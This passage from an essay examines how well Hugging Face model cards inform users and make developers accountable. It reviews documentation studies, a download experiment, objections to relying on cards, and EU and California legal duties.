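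Adding the published figure would have taken one edit. Under the template, the project organizer handles such updates. BLOOM's card has 28 authors and a group email address for questions, but it does not name anyone responsible for keeping it current.

The cards for BLOOM's smaller versions suggest that a better layout does not solve this problem. In September 2024, the Hugging Face card for the version with 1.7 billion parameters followed the later template. The technical specifications had moved from near the top to near the end, and the recommendations now came directly after the risks they address. This order helps readers decide whether the model is suitable. But the card still contained the old wording about output that "is not correct" and the promises of more test scores and a carbon estimate after training. It also gave the end of training as 20 May 2022, six days before the card's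 own date.

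## Judging whether model cards inform users and make developers accountable

Ozoani described the purpose of this work in August 2023, in the abstract for *Model Documentation* (2023), the talk at EuroSciPy. The abstract presents documentation as a way to discuss openly the ethical problems in a model's outputs or in how people made it, "with the aim of inclusivity, fairness and accountability". It does not explain how a document would make anyone accountable, but the Guidebook and the template supply most of the steps:

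1. **Disclosure.** The developer states what the model is for and where it fails. The template has headings for both.
2. **Choice and objection.** People read this and act on it. A buyer may pick another model, and someone affected by the model may object to its use. The Guidebook counts both among a card's readers.
3. **Answering.** Someone identifiable explains or corrects the model. Hugging Face gives accountability as one reason to list a card's authors, and asks for a contact who can take questions and corrections.

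In the invented housing office, a manager who reads in the model card that the classifier misses short Polish emails can tell staff to read those first. A tenant whose message about a broken boiler went unread can cite the same warning and ask why the office relied on the classifier anyway. Neither would know to do this without the warning. Even with it, the tenant gets no answer if the data team never opens its shared inbox.

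In the Guidebook, Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell acknowledge that people who work on responsible AI sometimes disagree about how documentation leads to change.

### What 32,111 cards disclosed

Ozoani co-wrote the largest study of disclosure from the Guidebook's period with Liang and colleagues. It uses a snapshot of the Hub from October 2022, two months before the Guidebook came out, so it describes the problem the Guidebook addressed rather than the Guidebook's effects. Of 74,970 repositories, 32,111 (42.8%) had cards, and these accounted for most downloads. The text of the paper also gives the share as 44.2%, which doesn't match the counts.

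The researchers searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had written:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model, and much less often how well it worked or where it failed. They contributed little even to the environmental impact sections, which appeared in 2.0% of cards. Of those 639 cards, 542 contained text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model and write part of its card. Software can record emissions during training more easily than it can work out whom a model might harm.

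The sections that model cards do include may also leave out information readers need. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses warned against misuse or unsuitable uses, and evaluation sections tended to give only overall scores.

The same team published a journal version in July 2024, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. It shows that the share of cards with a limitations section fell between 2020 and 2022. Ozoani's talk abstract is more positive, describing documentation centred on risks as more standard than before and expected at launches such as GPT-4's. Both can be true, because a few prominent launches hardly affect an average over thousands of uploads. Even among the top 100 cards, though, only 20% had all the recommended sections.

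### The experiment with 42 cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards change what people do. From the 5,000 most downloaded models, they chose 42 that were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the average length was nearly 600 words. Liang and colleagues do not name the writer. In the journal version, they list two Hugging Face employees as co-authors, Rajani and Ozoani, and credit Ozoani with helping to collect and prepare the experiment's data.

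The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next. They used 92 similar models, whose cards they left unchanged, as a comparison group. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, dividing each model's figures by its earlier average so that the most popular models would not dominate the results.

Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that received cards. Whatever affects all the models equally, such as a quiet week, should cancel out:

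> effect of the cards = change in models given cards − change in comparison models
>
> first batch: 2.2% − 2.4% = −0.2 percentage points

The cards made no visible difference in the first batch. In the second, downloads rose by 29.0%, while the comparison models showed no significant change. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 16 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.6% to 47.5%.

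The authors suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and a holiday that reduced all downloads should have reduced them in the comparison group too. They also mention the small sample, which seems the more likely reason for such different results. The experiment no longer appears in the abstract of the journal version.

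Even a clear rise in downloads would have shown only that more people or programs fetched the models. *Learning From the Best* points out that downloads include automated requests from scripts and applications. A good card might also lower the count by showing readers that the model was wrong for their task. The RiskRAG studies come closer to testing whether a card informs anyone. In those studies, people chose more cautiously after reading specific risk reports.

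The experiment did not test accountability. The person who wrote the cards for the 42 models had not necessarily built any of them. Such cards are useful to readers but don't make the developers accountable.

### Newer counts and their denominators

In *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) examined the Hub as of June 2024. Of 456,545 usable models, 15.9% had documentation of an evaluation and 2.2% had documentation of risks. About one in a thousand had documentation of all three of evaluation, risks and carbon emissions.

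It would be wrong to conclude that risk documentation had collapsed from 17.4% to 2.2%. Liang's team calculated their percentages from models that had cards, while Chakraborti's team included usable models without one. The 2022 figures can be put on a similar footing:

> 17.4% of 32,111 cards ≈ 5,590 models, or 7.5% of 74,970 repositories
>
> 15.4% of 32,111 cards ≈ 4,950 models, or 6.6% of 74,970 repositories

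On this basis, the share with risks or limitations is still lower in 2024, but the share with an evaluation is higher. Neither difference reliably shows a trend, because Chakraborti's team left out repositories that did not seem ready to use and detected sections differently.

Chakraborti and colleagues also excluded filler. Some training software creates a card from Hugging Face's template and leaves "More information needed" under the headings, or a stock sentence telling people to be aware of the model's risks without naming any. After excluding this text, they report that risk documentation was much rarer than in the earlier study, even as a share of models with cards. This complicates the Guidebook's approach, because a template that makes a card easier to write also makes it easier to publish one with the right headings and only filler under them.

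Model cards had become common by 2025, when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg's *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found them for 67.04% of 1.86 million models. The median card had about 238 words. An adapted model's card was on average about half as long as the original model's, and about 30% of adapted models had cards labeled as automatically generated. Warnings in the original card can easily get lost this way, and users of the adapted model may never open that card.

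In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to turn the Hub's documentation into inventories that software can read. Among 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, the tool found technical limitations for 16.74%, a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%, and intended uses for none. The zero reflects the tool's limits more than the cards' contents, since most of the popular cards sampled for *Learning From the Best* mention uses, limitations or risks. The other figures are therefore rough too.

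| Count | Data from | Percentage of what | Limitations or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 models with cards | 17.4% |
| The same count, recalculated | October 2022 | 74,970 repositories | 7.5% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models | 2.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | 16.7% (technical limitations) |

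Documentation rates can be much higher in smaller samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that roughly 60% of 100 cards include out-of-scope uses, but a hundred cards of varied types are weak evidence about millions of uploads. In each of the large counts, fewer than a fifth of the models covered have documented limitations or risks.

### Which developers document risks

Chakraborti and colleagues analysed about 7,000 models whose training data was public. After allowing for differences such as size, popularity and team, they found that models with a documented evaluation had 2.49 times the odds of documenting risks. If a model without a documented evaluation had a 10% chance of documenting risks, an otherwise similar model with one would have a chance of about 22%.

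On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by average score on six tests, more accurate models were less likely to document risks. Among the 789 models the team studied, a model one standard deviation more accurate than another had 53.4% lower odds of documenting risks, which would turn a 10% chance into about 5%. Only 8.7% of the models, or roughly 69, documented risks at all, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study also can't show that competition caused developers to leave risks out. Still, the result fits the incentives, because a leaderboard rewards higher scores and gives no credit for describing a model's failures.

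Models for medicine or finance were no more likely than others to document risks. One would expect some difference if developers wrote the risk sections with affected people in mind. Bigger teams did better, which supports the Guidebook's view that a card needs several kinds of expertise, but individuals had contributed 87.57% of the usable models.

### Objections to relying on cards

One objection to model cards is that developers don't have to write them. Hugging Face only recommends cards, and tells developers that they can leave out sections. Most of the models people download already have cards, but these are often incomplete. In 2022, the cards for 61 of the 100 most-downloaded models had no limitations section.

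Requiring cards for every model would probably produce more filler. Requiring them only for heavily downloaded models would affect many more users per card and leave few enough cards for people to read. *Learning From the Best* suggests a milder measure: the platform could automatically check for missing sections on limitations and intended use. The check would need to recognise placeholder text, or developers could pass it by leaving the template unchanged.

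Another objection is that nobody checks whether a card is accurate. Liang and colleagues note that cards, unlike scientific papers, are not peer reviewed. The withdrawn test results on BLOOM's card show that even a careful project can publish wrong numbers.

Hugging Face now offers a partial remedy for test scores. It gives a score a "verified" badge if the test ran on the company's own computing service with Inspect, an open-source testing program. Anyone can also submit a result for someone else's model, and the page displays it with a "community" badge while the suggested edit is still open. An outsider can therefore publish a poor score before the model's owner agrees to it. The badges don't cover the card's prose, so a developer can earn one for a benchmark score and still write that the model has no known biases.

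The most serious objection is that disclosure may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. The template has a field for a contact, but nothing obliges that person to reply. Even binding terms seem to have limited force on the Hub. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 cases in which one model derived from another and found that the licence changed in about 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes against the original's terms. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, bans certain uses and requires developers to pass its terms on, yet developers who replaced it most often chose licences without such conditions. If developers can drop a licence with so little consequence, advice in a model card will not restrain them much.

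A reasonable defence is that cards were never supposed to make developers accountable on their own. A buyer can write a card's claims into a contract, a journalist can test them, and a regulator can compare them with the company's internal records. Having a specific written claim helps all three. The card is therefore evidence, and institutions outside the Hub determine whether anyone has to answer for it.

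### Legal duties

Some of those institutions now exist. The European Union's AI Act has, since August 2025, placed documentation duties on developers of new general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 53, they must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, that regulators can request
- tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do
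- adopt a policy on copyright
- publish a summary of the training data

Chakraborti and colleagues describe open-source AI as largely exempt from strict reporting standards. More exactly, developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence need not supply the technical documentation or the information for businesses. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

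California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and makes no exception for open models. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact them. They can do this in a model card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about such risk. The law does not require disaggregated evaluation.

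Both laws focus on large or general-purpose models. Someone who adapts a small classifier and uploads it to the Hub usually has no duty under either law to write a model card.
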